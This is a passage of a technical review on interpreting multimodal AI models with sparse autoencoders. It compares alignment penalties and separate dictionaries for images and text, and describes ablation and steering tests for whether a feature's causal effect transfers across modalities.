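With SigLIP2, the full method was slightly worse than the standard SAE on CIFAR-10. The researchers used a weight of 0.01 for SigLIP2 and AIMv2, compared with 0.05 for CLIP, and hid fewer features. The smaller gain might therefore be due to milder training rather than a difference between the models. But the standard SAE was already within about two points of SigLIP2's own accuracy, so there was little room for improvement.

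### The alignment penalty

The term that Dhimoïla and colleagues add to the loss is stricter than their assumption that a shared concept has equal energy in both modalities. It rewards a high cosine similarity between the activations for an image and those for its caption. Feature B could satisfy the assumption, because dog photos and sentences about tax law can activate it with equal energy, but the added term wouldn't reward it, because those sentences aren't captions for those photos.

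A feature that fires on every input can satisfy the penalty without matching images to their captions. If its activation is always 3, and the other activations for an image and its caption each have a combined length of 1 and don't overlap, the cosine similarity is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The similarity would be just as high with the wrong caption. For CLIP, the researchers found that penalty weights below 0.0001 had almost no effect, and that always-on features regularly appeared above 0.001. They chose the largest weight that lowered explained variance by less than 0.05, and reported no always-on features under this rule.

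To check whether the penalty recovers real shared features or creates false ones, they applied it to the two artificial data sets described earlier. SAEs with and without the penalty reconstructed both data sets almost perfectly, so reconstruction quality couldn't show which dictionary was right.

| True directions | SAE | Distance from true directions | Similarity to true activations |
|---|---|---|---|
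| Different | Without penalty | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | With penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Nearly identical | Without penalty | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Nearly identical | With penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |

The penalty helps when the true features are shared and does no clear harm when they aren't. This shows that an ordinary SAE can miss shared features. But a similarity of 0.52 is far from 1, so even the improved dictionary's features often fire on the wrong inputs. The test also covers only two settings of the directions, whereas a real model probably has concepts with every degree of alignment.

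On real models, the penalty raised ρ in all six cases. For the small CLIP model, ρ went from 0.33 to 4.23, which raises the share of the bridge total from 25 to 81 percent. The paper describes a more than tenfold increase across models, but in the other five ρ grew only by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. The small CLIP model also started with the lowest ρ. An ordinary TopK dictionary for it has a ρ of 1.98, so part of the rise only makes up for the low value that matching pursuit gives without the penalty. In the larger dictionaries, the penalty raised ρ from 1.13 to 2.69, but TopK across a batch reached 2.71 without it.

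Their other main metric, Functional and Distributional Agreement (FDA), compares the alignment that bimodal features provide with the energy they use. It treats the energies in each modality as a distribution that adds up to 1, and finds the cheapest way to turn the image distribution into the text distribution. Moving energy from feature i to feature j costs 1 minus the cosine between their directions, and leaving it in place costs nothing. Each bit of energy then contributes its amount times that cosine to the alignment. If α is the contribution of pairs with a bimodal feature, β is that of the other pairs, and ε is the bimodal features' share of all energy, then

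FDA = (α/β) / (ε/(1 − ε))

Suppose one bimodal feature has 40 percent of the energy in each modality, and the other 60 percent belongs to an image marker in images and a text marker in text. If the cosine between the two markers is 0.1, α is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and β is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. FDA is then (0.4/0.06)/(0.4/0.6), or 10.

This calculation doesn't use the pairing between captions and images. In the example, the score would be 10 whether the bimodal feature was A or B. A high FDA therefore can't show that features have the same meaning in both modalities. With the penalty, FDA rose from 2.63 to 4.56 for the small CLIP model and from 8.83 to 34.95 for SigLIP. But TopK without a penalty reached 8.77 on the small CLIP model, almost twice the aligned dictionary's 4.56. In the larger CLIP dictionaries, the penalty lowered FDA slightly, from 2.79 to 2.57.

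### Making the encoder itself sparse

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) drops the separate dictionary and trains the encoder itself to produce sparse vectors, which directly pushes the model to share features between images and text. In an SAE for ordinary CLIP, D and its counterpart can still help match a photo with its caption because their directions have a cosine of 0.6. When each feature is its own output coordinate, different features have perpendicular directions. An image and a caption then gain similarity only from coordinates active on both, so a pair like D and its counterpart would add none.

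The resulting share of multimodal features may be high, but it describes a new model. It shows that a model can represent text and images with common sparse features, but not whether CLIP does.

### Hidden features or forced ones?

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that shared features account for the alignment between images and text, and that ordinary training obscures them by mixing shared and unimodal features. Lee and colleagues reply that the image and text directions for a concept often differ, so forcing them into one feature loses information. They propose training a separate SAE for each modality, then matching the features by correlation.

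They calculate when a penalty makes merging worthwhile for a single concept with a cosine of ρ between its two directions (this ρ has nothing to do with the bridge ratio). Splitting the concept gives a reconstruction loss of zero, and merging it gives a total loss of 1 − ρ if the concept always has a strength of 1. In their version of the alignment penalty, which doesn't scale the activations to length 1, a merged feature earns a reward of λ(1 + ρ)/2. Merging therefore pays when

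λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The penalty λ has to exceed 0.5 to merge a concept with a cosine of 0.6, but about 0.05 is enough when the cosine is 0.95. A moderate penalty would therefore merge the nearly aligned concepts and leave the others split, which is arguably what a researcher would want. The danger is a penalty strong enough to merge the others too.

Under the group-sparse loss, with the same cosine and a strength of 1, the best dictionary splits the concept if λ is below 0.54, merges it between 0.54 and 1.26, and has no active feature for it above 1.26, because leaving the concept out then adds less to the loss than the penalty would. Concepts in a real vector are weaker, which lowers these limits. If 32 equally strong, perpendicular features make up a vector of length 1, each has a strength of about 0.18, and a λ of 0.05 would merge only directions with a cosine above about 0.8. This is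 a rough estimate, since the theory covers one concept at a time, but it suggests that Kaushik and colleagues chose a λ too small to merge a concept like baseball, whose cosine is 0.58.

Lee and colleagues also compared the methods on CLIP, giving each the same total number of parameters. For COCO, the table gives the reconstruction error and the percentage of images for which the activations ranked a correct caption first:

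| Method | Error on COCO | Correct caption | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| The same with the alignment penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| The same with the group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching features after training was much better than the group-sparse loss at finding captions and slightly worse on ImageNet. The group-sparse loss increased reconstruction error by 17 percent. Researchers arguing against this loss also found that it raised ImageNet accuracy by 11 points, so its benefit for classification is probably real.

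The result for the alignment penalty is less convincing. Its scores varied by about two points over three runs, so the drop from 6.1 to 4.7 percent could be noise. Also, Lee and colleagues added the penalty to a TopK SAE, while Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it and chose its weight for matching pursuit. The comparison shows that the penalty doesn't help every dictionary, but it doesn't show that the penalty fails with matching pursuit.

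Separate dictionaries also did better on a larger CLIP model and on OpenCLIP. Their advantage was largest with 16 active features and smaller with 64, where they still led at finding images from captions and at placing a correct match in the top ten. The number of active features therefore affects how the methods rank.

Each side's results partly support the other. In the results of Dhimoïla and colleagues, the alignment penalty raised the squared error for the small CLIP model from 0.141 to 0.163, or by 16 percent, about as much as the group-sparse loss did in the rival comparison. The same change looks smaller when expressed as explained variance, which fell from 0.859 to 0.837. Lee and colleagues predict this trade-off. For SigLIP2, however, the error stayed at 0.115 while the bridge ratio doubled from 0.71 to 1.48. Training with the penalty therefore produced a dictionary with more sharing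 and equally good reconstruction, so the ordinary dictionary can't have been the only accurate description of the model.

The artificial data show the same division. A single SAE reconstructed the data better than two smaller ones when Lee and colleagues gave each concept the same direction in both modalities. When they instead set the cosine between a concept's two directions to 0.5, increasing the alignment penalty made the activations more similar but the learned directions less accurate. Each data set suits the method whose assumption it satisfies. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far apart a concept's text and image directions are in real models, which may vary by concept.

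Separate dictionaries for text and images don't give a neutral percentage of shared features either. Before matching, every feature belongs to one modality, so the percentage is zero. One-to-one matching pairs nearly every live feature, however weak the correlation, so counting every pair as shared would bring the percentage close to 100. The count is informative only if it includes only pairs that pass the tests for split concepts.

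### Scoring a dictionary on what it was trained to do

Training a dictionary with a loss that rewards it for activating the same features on an image and its caption will tend to produce more features that fire on both. Counting those features afterwards confirms that the training worked, but doesn't establish whether the model had shared features that ordinary training missed or the loss merged features that the model keeps apart.

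Some metrics are more circular than others because they measure what the dictionary was trained to produce. The group-sparse loss directly encourages text and images to activate the same features, and the count of bimodal features and zero-shot accuracy both depend on these shared activations. The alignment penalty rewards joint activation on matching pairs, which is also one of the two factors in a bridge score.

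Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that their modality classifier is more independent. It uses all inputs, while the penalty affects a feature only on the few pairs where that feature is active. The penalty also doesn't act on unimodal features, yet their directions became better classifiers too. This is a good argument, but the overall classifier score improved much less than ρ did. It rose from 0.847 to 0.915 for the small CLIP model, and by 0.002 to 0.031 for the other five.

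Labelling the features provides another partly independent test. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize blond hair in CLIP's image vectors, named each feature after the word or phrase with the most similar text vector, and listed the features that contributed most. The list from the group-sparse dictionary was mainly phrases about blond people, while the list from the standard dictionary included "cactus" and "heron". This is a single example, and the naming method puts image-only features at a disadvantage because it compares their directions with text, so a feature named "cactus" may still respond to blond hair in photographs.

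Four checks help to separate discovery from the effects of the loss.

A dictionary can learn accidental links between particular images and captions. Scoring it on held-out pairs, preferably from another collection, filters out these links, but not links between things that regularly occur together. For example, a loss based on pairs can merge dogs in images with leashes in text, and the merged feature will score well on held-out pairs too.

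One control is to compute the same score on mismatched pairs. If the activations of matching pairs have an average cosine of 0.50 and those of mismatched pairs have 0.45, most of the similarity comes from features that fire on almost everything. A stricter control is to train another dictionary with the new loss on shuffled captions. Suppose 30 percent of features are bimodal in a standard dictionary, 55 percent with the new loss, and 42 percent with the new loss and shuffled captions (illustrative numbers). Then 12 of the 25 points gained with the new loss appear even without correct pairs.

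It helps to measure reconstruction error separately for images and text. If the two errors started out equal, an overall increase of 5 percent could mean 5 percent for both, or no change for images and 10 percent for text. In the second case, the dictionary may have moved its shared features towards the image directions at the expense of text. It also helps to measure the error on inputs that contain a particular concept, because losing a fifth of the dog direction hardly affects the average error over all photographs.

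The alignment penalty made CLIP dictionaries less repeatable, although it should narrow the range of possible dictionaries. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the average distance between dictionaries from different seeds rose from 0.15 to 0.22 with the penalty, compared with 0.31 for TopK. A shared feature that appears in only one of five aligned dictionaries is weak evidence about the model, even if it passes every other test.

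The matched concept set is also useful here because neither dictionary was trained on it. Suppose a researcher prepares sets for 50 concepts, including dogs without leashes and leashes without dogs. An ordinary dictionary has a feature that is selective in both modalities for 20 of the concepts, and an aligned dictionary has one for 28. If reconstruction is equally good in each modality and the result holds across seeds, the eight additional concepts suggest that the ordinary dictionary missed some shared features. If the aligned dictionary has twice as many bimodal features but still has selective ones for only 20 concepts, the extra features fire on both modalities without representing more of the tested concepts in both.

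## Testing whether the causal effect transfers

Feature A fires on dogs in both photos and sentences, but the model may use it in only one of them. A later layer responds to a direction only if its weights pick that direction up. If the model relies on A for sentences but on other features, such as fur, for photos, A's activations, selectivity and correlation across caption pairs will look the same as if it used A for both. To find the difference, the researcher has to change the feature and measure what happens to the output:

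1. Choose an output and score it by the same rule for photos and sentences.
2. Ablate the feature on inputs where it is active.
3. Steer with the feature on inputs where it is absent.
4. Repeat both interventions with control features, and check unrelated outputs for damage.

### Choosing what to measure

In a multimodal language model, the researcher can follow every photo and every sentence with the same question, such as "Which animal is this about?", and record the probability p that the next word is "dog". It is best to convert this to log-odds:

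log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A drop of 2.0 in log-odds takes a probability from 99 to 93 percent, or from 50 to 12 percent. If the model's predictions start out more certain for photos than for sentences, equal effects on log-odds would look very unequal as percentages.

This test should use only the dog sentences that don't contain the word "dog". Otherwise the model can copy its answer from the sentence, which it can't do with a photo. The photos shouldn't contain the word either.

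### Ablating the feature where it is active

The simplest ablation subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation vector h:

h′ = h − zd

where z is the feature's activation and d is its decoder direction. Everything else in h stays the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Replacing h with a reconstruction that lacks the feature would also delete that part, and the output might change for this reason alone.

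Batra and colleagues use a more thorough method. They remove everything along the feature's direction, whether or not the feature is active:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

(d has length 1.) They do this at every layer, on the outputs of the attention block, the block after it and the whole layer, so that later layers can't write the direction back in. If they ablated it at only one layer, the model might rebuild the dog direction from its representations of fur and a leash.

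This projection can make the comparison between modalities unfair by removing more from one than from the other. Suppose the dot product with A's direction averages 1.0 on image tokens without a dog and 0 on text tokens without a dog, and that a dog adds 2.0 in both. The projection would remove 3.0 from image tokens with a dog but only 2.0 from text tokens with a dog. Lowering the dot product to the same modality's dog-free average would remove 2.0 from each.

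The result also depends on the layer. Rajaram and colleagues found that deleting all image tokens after layer 12 of LLaVA-Next hardly affected the model's descriptions. Similarly, Kachko and colleagues found that steering image tokens alone largely failed at layer 29 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, probably because the visual information had already moved elsewhere. A dog feature that has no effect on image tokens that late may have had one at an earlier layer. Sentence tokens may pass on their information at a different depth, so it makes sense to run the test at several layers.

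### Steering where the feature is absent

An ablation that changes nothing may only mean that the model has other evidence of a dog. Steering avoids this problem by adding the feature to inputs without a dog:

h′ = h + αd

where α is the strength. If this makes the model report a dog, the direction is enough to produce the effect, even if the model doesn't need it on real dog photos.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a multimodal language model a plain white image, add one SAE feature to every position in its image encoder, and ask the model what it sees. For one feature, the label based on the images that activated it most was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but steering on the white image, which has no bird to mislead the model, produced a description of thin branches with small, dark berries.

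They scored each description by generating new images from it and checking whether these activated the feature more than random images did. The AUC was 0.68 for Gemma 3 and 0.66 for InternVL3. Descriptions based on top images reached 0.72 to 0.79, so steering is a weaker labelling method, though a useful complement. They steer only the image encoder, which is half of a transfer test; the other half would add the same feature to a neutral sentence.

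### Matching the size of the intervention

Steering a direction at a strength far outside its normal range can have odd effects. In the earlier pooling example, a feature's activations added up to 22 over the 500 tokens of a dog photo and to 3 over the 10 tokens of a dog sentence. Adding 3.0 to every image token would add 1,500, or 68 times the natural total, so steering text and images at the same strength of 3 would not be a fair comparison.

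Copying the feature's natural activation pattern is safer. For a dog feature, the researcher adds it to a dog-sized patch of a photo or to one or two tokens of a sentence, using activations drawn from real dog examples in the same modality. If the dictionary's decoder directions don't all have length 1, the quantity to match is the activation times the length of the feature's direction.

Published studies rarely use steering vectors this small. Xing and colleagues tested their emotion directions by adding a vector half as long as the model's average activation to every image token. If an activation were the sum of 50 equally strong, perpendicular features, each would be about 14 percent (1/√50) as long as the activation, so the added vector would be roughly 3.5 times as long as a single feature's contribution. Adding a vector this large can test whether a direction can affect the output at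 all, but it provides little evidence of how much the feature does on ordinary inputs.

### Controls and side effects

Any change to the activations may disturb the output a little, so the effect of A needs a baseline. The usual choice is random directions of the same length, which Xing and colleagues found had almost no effect on a model's emotion judgments. But most random directions may have little effect because the model never uses them. A stricter control is an activation-matched feature, which fires on the same inputs about as strongly as A but represents something other than dogs. For photos and sentences about dogs in the park, this might be a grass feature. Ferrando and colleagues used random vectors and randomly chosen other features as baselines, and both produced much worse descriptions than the right feature did.

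Several dozen controls are better than one. If their effects on the log-odds of "dog" average 0.2 and never exceed 0.6, an effect of 2.0 from the tested feature stands out.

The intervention may also damage the model in general, so that it stops answering "dog" because it can no longer answer questions at all. Batra and colleagues check for this by measuring the effect of each ablation on three kinds of questions. For spatial features, these are questions about spatial relations, general questions about images, and questions about relations that aren't spatial, such as "wears" or "made of". Removing one PaliGemma 2 feature for "right side of" lowered spatial accuracy by 30.6 points, while general accuracy rose by 0.3 points and accuracy on non-spatial relations didn't change. Across three model families, removing the top features lowered spatial accuracy by an average of 10.1 to 14.6 points,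 and general accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 points.

These drops are probably overestimates, because Batra and colleagues list the features with the largest drops and tested each one on questions similar to those that had activated it most. The drops would probably be smaller on new questions, though the contrast with general accuracy is too large to be explained by selection alone. The experiment also covers only one modality, because the spatial information always came from a photo and the ablation affected only text tokens. A matching test would describe the scene in words ("the cup is to the left of the plate") and ask the same questions.

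### The transfer ratio

Suppose that ablating A lowers the log-odds of "dog" by 2.0 on dog photos and by 1.5 on dog sentences, and that ablating an activation-matched control lowers them by 0.2 on each (all illustrative). The transfer ratio compares the two effects after subtracting the control:

transfer ratio = (1.5 − 0.2) / (2.0 − 0.2) = 1.3/1.8 ≈ 0.72

A ratio of 1 means the feature matters equally in both modalities, and 0 means it has no specific effect on sentences. If each difference has a standard error of 0.15, the 95 percent interval for A is roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

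Ablating B might also lower the log-odds by 2.0 on photos, but B is inactive on nearly all dog sentences, so ablating it there has no more effect than ablating the control. Ablating it on sentences about tax law, where it is active, doesn't make "dog" less likely either. Its ratio is therefore near 0. Neither the photos nor the sentences contain the word "dog", so C is inactive on all of these inputs and has no ratio.

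The ratio for A depends on both how strongly the feature fires and how the model uses it. The earlier figures imply that A's average activation, where it fires, is about 0.63 on photos and 0.48 on sentences. If ablation removes amounts proportional to these averages, the net effect per unit of activation is about 2.9 on photos and 2.7 on sentences. These are almost equal, so the model may use A in the same way in both modalities, with a smaller effect on sentences because A fires more weakly there. Steering photos and sentences with equal amounts of the feature would test this directly.

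D needs a different test because ablating an inactive feature has no effect. The researcher can add D's direction to the model's activations on sentences that don't mention a dog, then do the same with its text counterpart's direction and compare the results. If the counterpart raises the log-odds by 1.6, D by 1.0 and a control by 0.2, then after subtracting the control, D recovers 0.8/1.4, or 57 percent, of the counterpart's effect. This is about what one would expect if the two directions have a cosine of 0.6 and the model responds only to the part of D's direction that lies along the counterpart's.

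### When the ratio misleads

A small denominator can make the ratio large even when the feature does almost nothing in either modality. For example, net effects of 0.1 on photos and 0.2 on sentences give a ratio of 2.0. The ratio should therefore always be reported with both effects.

This problem appears in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* by Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026). They studied three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they computed one direction from text and another from images by averaging the difference in activations over 100 pairs of opposite examples, such as a happy and a sad person. They then added each direction to both text and image tokens as the model generated them. They gave a judge model the steered and unsteered outputs, unlabeled and in random order, and it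 picked the one that showed more of the concept.

Their measure, cross-modal recovery, resembles the transfer ratio. It divides the success of a direction from the other modality by the success of the native direction, with both averaged over a range of strengths. These are the averages over models and layers:

| Concept | Text direction, steering images | Image direction, steering text |
|---|---|---|
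| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean of all eight | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Directions from text appear to transfer better than directions from images. However, native image directions worked poorly in two of the three models, with a success score of about 0.44 compared with 0.83 in the third. Text directions had average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20 in the middle layers of those two models, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mainly to the weak native directions. The comparison also doesn't hold strength constant, because each combination has its own range of strengths and transferred directions need larger ones.

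The asymmetry for size is harder to attribute to a weak denominator, since recovery in text was only 0.32. Averaging the text-to-image and image-to-text results would give 0.72 and hide the asymmetry. Researchers should therefore test transfer both ways whenever they derive a direction from one modality.

These directions don't come from a sparse dictionary, and steering image generation is different from changing how a model interprets a photo, but the controls still apply to dictionary features.

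### Directions that only promote a word

The most important false positive is a direction that makes the model output the word "dog" without representing the content of the image or text. In its last step, a language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final activation vector with a vector for that word. A feature whose direction lies close to the vector for "dog" will raise that word's score whether the input is a photo, a sentence or a blank page, so its effect transfers with a ratio near 1.

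The risk is greatest when the researcher steers late layers or the answer's tokens. When Kachko and colleagues steered text in late layers, simply adding a direction often beat their own method. They suggest this happened because a large enough push can force a change of vocabulary. Steering only a photo's tokens is safer because the model's answer comes from a later position, but attention can still copy the word's direction forward.

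One remedy is to ask questions whose answers don't name the concept. Here are illustrative increases in log-odds, net of controls, after adding A or a feature that only promotes the word "dog" to inputs about cats:

| Question | Answer scored | A, photos | A, sentences | Word feature, photos | Word feature, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is it? | "dog" | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
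| Would it fetch a stick? | "yes" | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Does it climb trees? | "no" | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The word feature succeeds easily on the first question but fails on the other two. Including a question whose correct answer is "no" guards against features that only make the model more likely to answer "yes".

Xing and colleagues ran a test of this kind. The words with the highest scores along each of their emotion directions generally describe that emotion, so the directions clearly promote emotion words. But when they steered the model on photos of faces, they also compared the probabilities of "safe" and "dangerous". Anger and fear shifted the answer towards "dangerous", and happiness shifted it towards "safe". Steering changed the model's answer about emotion on 47 percent of photos on average, but its answer about gender on only 2 percent, so steering hadn't just made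 the model erratic. However, a direction for anger may promote the word "dangerous" too. The dot product between the direction and that word's vector would settle this.

That dot product also estimates how much of an effect is direct. If steering at the answer's position raises the log-odds of "dog" by 3.0, and the direction's own contribution to the final scores accounts for 2.7 of this, only 0.3 came through the rest of the model. Another check is to subtract the word's vector from the direction and steer again, although this may also remove part of the concept.

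The researcher can also measure changes in later-layer features instead of the final answer. Removing A from a photo should weaken later features for things that follow from the presence of a dog, such as barking or pets, and leave features for colours or furniture unchanged. Removing A from a sentence should weaken the same later features. A high correlation between the two lists of changes suggests that A has the same role in both modalities. A direction that only promotes a word would mostly affect features for that word. The later dictionary may itself have separate features for images and text, in which case the researcher has to pair them first.

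Transfer from text to generated images largely avoids this confound, because image tokens have their own vocabulary and promoting the word "formal" doesn't select any of them. Zeng and colleagues found that a direction for formal versus colloquial language changed the clothing and design in generated images. These are selected examples, but promoting words can't easily explain them.

### Similar effects from different directions

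Xing and colleagues also used directions derived from stories to steer how the models interpreted face photos. The cosine similarity between the text and image directions for the same emotion was only 0.15 to 0.31, yet the two directions had similar effects in all three models. In Qwen3-VL, the image directions raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other emotions by 1.43.

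This suggests that causal transfer doesn't require nearly identical directions. The later layers may respond mainly to the component the two directions share. But a simpler explanation is the size of the intervention. Adding a text direction with a cosine of 0.25 to the image direction, at half the length of an average activation, moves the activation along the image direction by 12.5 percent of that average length. That is close to the 14 percent estimated above for one ordinary feature, and might be enough to change the answer. If so, the text direction should lose its effect sooner than the image direction as the intervention strength is reduced.

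The cosine seems to matter somewhat. Across concepts, models and layers, Zeng and colleagues found a moderate rank correlation of 0.38 between the cosine of the two directions and recovery. The correlation was 0.76 for text directions steering images in one model, where the ratio was most reliable because the native directions worked well.

### Removing and replacing objects in photos

Kravets and colleagues used text features to change a model's output about particular objects. They had made image tokens fit the text SAE by training only the layer that feeds these tokens into the language model, while keeping the language model frozen. The language model must therefore have learned from text how to respond to a text direction on an image token.

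They chose 100 COCO photos in which the target object filled 2 to 30 percent of the picture, and used its bounding box to select image tokens. To remove the object, they subtracted its text direction from those tokens in the first few layers. To replace it, they added the direction of another object. A judge model then scored the new description:

- 0 if the intervention failed, for example because the old object was still there
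- 1 if it succeeded but the description gained details that weren't in the photo
- 2 if it succeeded without such errors

The table gives the number of photos with each score, and the mean:

| Method | Removal: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean | Replacement: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens trained to fit the text SAE | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
| Same steering, without that training | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
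| Best method that steers the image encoder | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |

The first and third methods failed about equally often at removal. The text features did better because the descriptions contained fewer invented details, though these were still common. For example, after the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there. The text features also failed less often at replacement.

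The middle row is useful evidence against word promotion. It used the same language model, directions and strength as the first row. If the direction for "dog" only promoted the word, it should have worked in both cases, but it almost never worked without the special training. However, image tokens without that training may be much longer vectors, which would make the same strength relatively weaker and could also explain the result.

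Kravets and colleagues also compared three interventions on a photo of a cat on a couch. Steering the cat's image tokens towards "dog" produced a dog on a couch with a pillow. Steering text tokens without the photo produced a generic dog in a park, and steering them with the photo present produced a dog playing in the grass next to a cat. They conclude that the first intervention changes what the model perceives. But this is a single photo, and swapping one word in the original description would give the same sentence. Another of their examples is more convincing. After they added a direction for danger to a dog's tokens, the model answered "No" when asked if the dog was safe to approach, an answer that doesn't require naming danger.

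With CLIP as the image encoder, the mean scores fell to 0.40 for removal and 0.18 for replacement. CLIP's dog features often peak outside the dog, so the bounding box may have selected the wrong tokens. The lower scores therefore don't show that the features have no causal role with CLIP.

The study shows that text directions can work on image tokens in a model trained for this purpose. It gives no transfer ratio because the researchers didn't remove or replace the same objects in sentences and score the results the same way. They used a fixed strength of 10 rather than each feature's natural activation. Like the high matching rate, the result is weak evidence about models without this training.

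### Crossing token types with component types

Kachko and colleagues compared interventions on image and text tokens in ordinary multimodal language models. Their components are clusters of activations, not SAE features, and each has a centre μ and a few directions of variation around it. A component is vision-dominated if at least 80 percent of the activations in its cluster come from image tokens, and text-dominated if at least 80 percent come from text tokens. To steer with a component, they move activations towards its centre:

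h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

They tested 50 components of each type on image tokens, text tokens or both. A judge model scored how well the output expressed the component's concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2, and they combined the two scores with a harmonic mean. At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, the median scores included these:

| Tokens steered | Component type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Vision-dominated | 1.307 |
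| Image | Text-dominated | 1.244 |
| Text | Vision-dominated | 0.921 |

The first two scores describe different components on the same kind of token, though Kachko and colleagues take their near equality as evidence that concepts transfer across modalities. The comparison closest to a transfer ratio is between the first and last rows, where the same vision-dominated components act on image tokens and on text tokens. That ratio is 0.921/1.307, or 0.70. At layer 16, it is 0.600/1.261, or 0.48.

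Neither ratio subtracts a control, and the two conditions used different prompts ("Describe the image:" and "I think that"). Each component's score is its best result over 15 strengths, which inflates all the scores compared with using a strength chosen in advance. Scoring random centres at their own best strengths would have shown how much of this is due to chance.

Moving an activation towards a centre also changes much more than adding one feature does. At the largest strength, 0.8, only 20 percent of the original activation remains. If the centre comes mostly from text tokens, an image token also takes on whatever text tokens have in common.

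Word promotion is a particular concern in this study. A language model selected components whose labels named things likely to appear as recognizable words in a short completion, and the judge then looked for the concept in the text. This is a sensible way to make scoring reliable, but it favours components that produce their own names.

The study includes a sparse dictionary as a baseline, with its own set of concepts. At layer 16, its median score was 0.000 for steering image tokens towards visual concepts and 0.378 for steering text tokens towards them. The second score can't be divided by the first because the first is zero, and the low scores mean that these features had little causal effect to transfer. The clusters scored far higher under the same judge, so they give better evidence for causal transfer in these models, but a sparse dictionary doesn't provide them.

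### Removing features from a dual encoder

A dual encoder produces no words, so the outcome has to be a similarity score. If x is a photo's vector and y a caption's, removing a feature from the photo changes their dot product to

x · y − z(d · y)

If photos and sentences were both compared with the same set of captions, the feature's effect per unit of activation would be identical in both modalities by definition, ignoring the rescaling of vectors to length 1. Ablation would then add no information beyond the activations. A better test is to remove A from photos and measure how well they still match dog captions, then remove A from sentences and measure how well they still match dog photos.

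Removing an image marker does no harm, because it changes a photo's similarity to every caption by about the same amount. Removing D lowers the similarity to dog captions in particular, so it can change which caption ranks first.

Dhimoïla and colleagues ran their deletion test, which removes all unimodal features at once, on dictionaries trained with the alignment penalty as well as on ordinary ones. These are the drops in matching accuracy:

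| Model | Drop with ordinary SAE | Drop with aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP, large | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

For the small CLIP model, the aligned dictionary cuts the drop in accuracy by almost half, but the drop is still 12.5 percentage points. This doesn't fit the paper's broader claim that the bimodal features carry all of the alignment between images and text.

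The smaller drops could mean that the aligned dictionaries moved shared information into bimodal features, as the researchers intended. They could also mean that there was less to remove, because the two dictionaries contain different unimodal features with different amounts of energy. Removing a random group of features with the same energy from each dictionary would help distinguish these explanations. Dhimoïla and colleagues also measured accuracy on the SAE's reconstructions instead of CLIP's own vectors, so the test can't detect matching information that the dictionary already lost.

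A result for a group of features also can't show that any particular one transfers. Removing all unimodal features would leave B in the dictionary, since it fires on both modalities. B would still add to the similarity between dog photos and sentences about tax law, but this would barely affect the whole model's accuracy.
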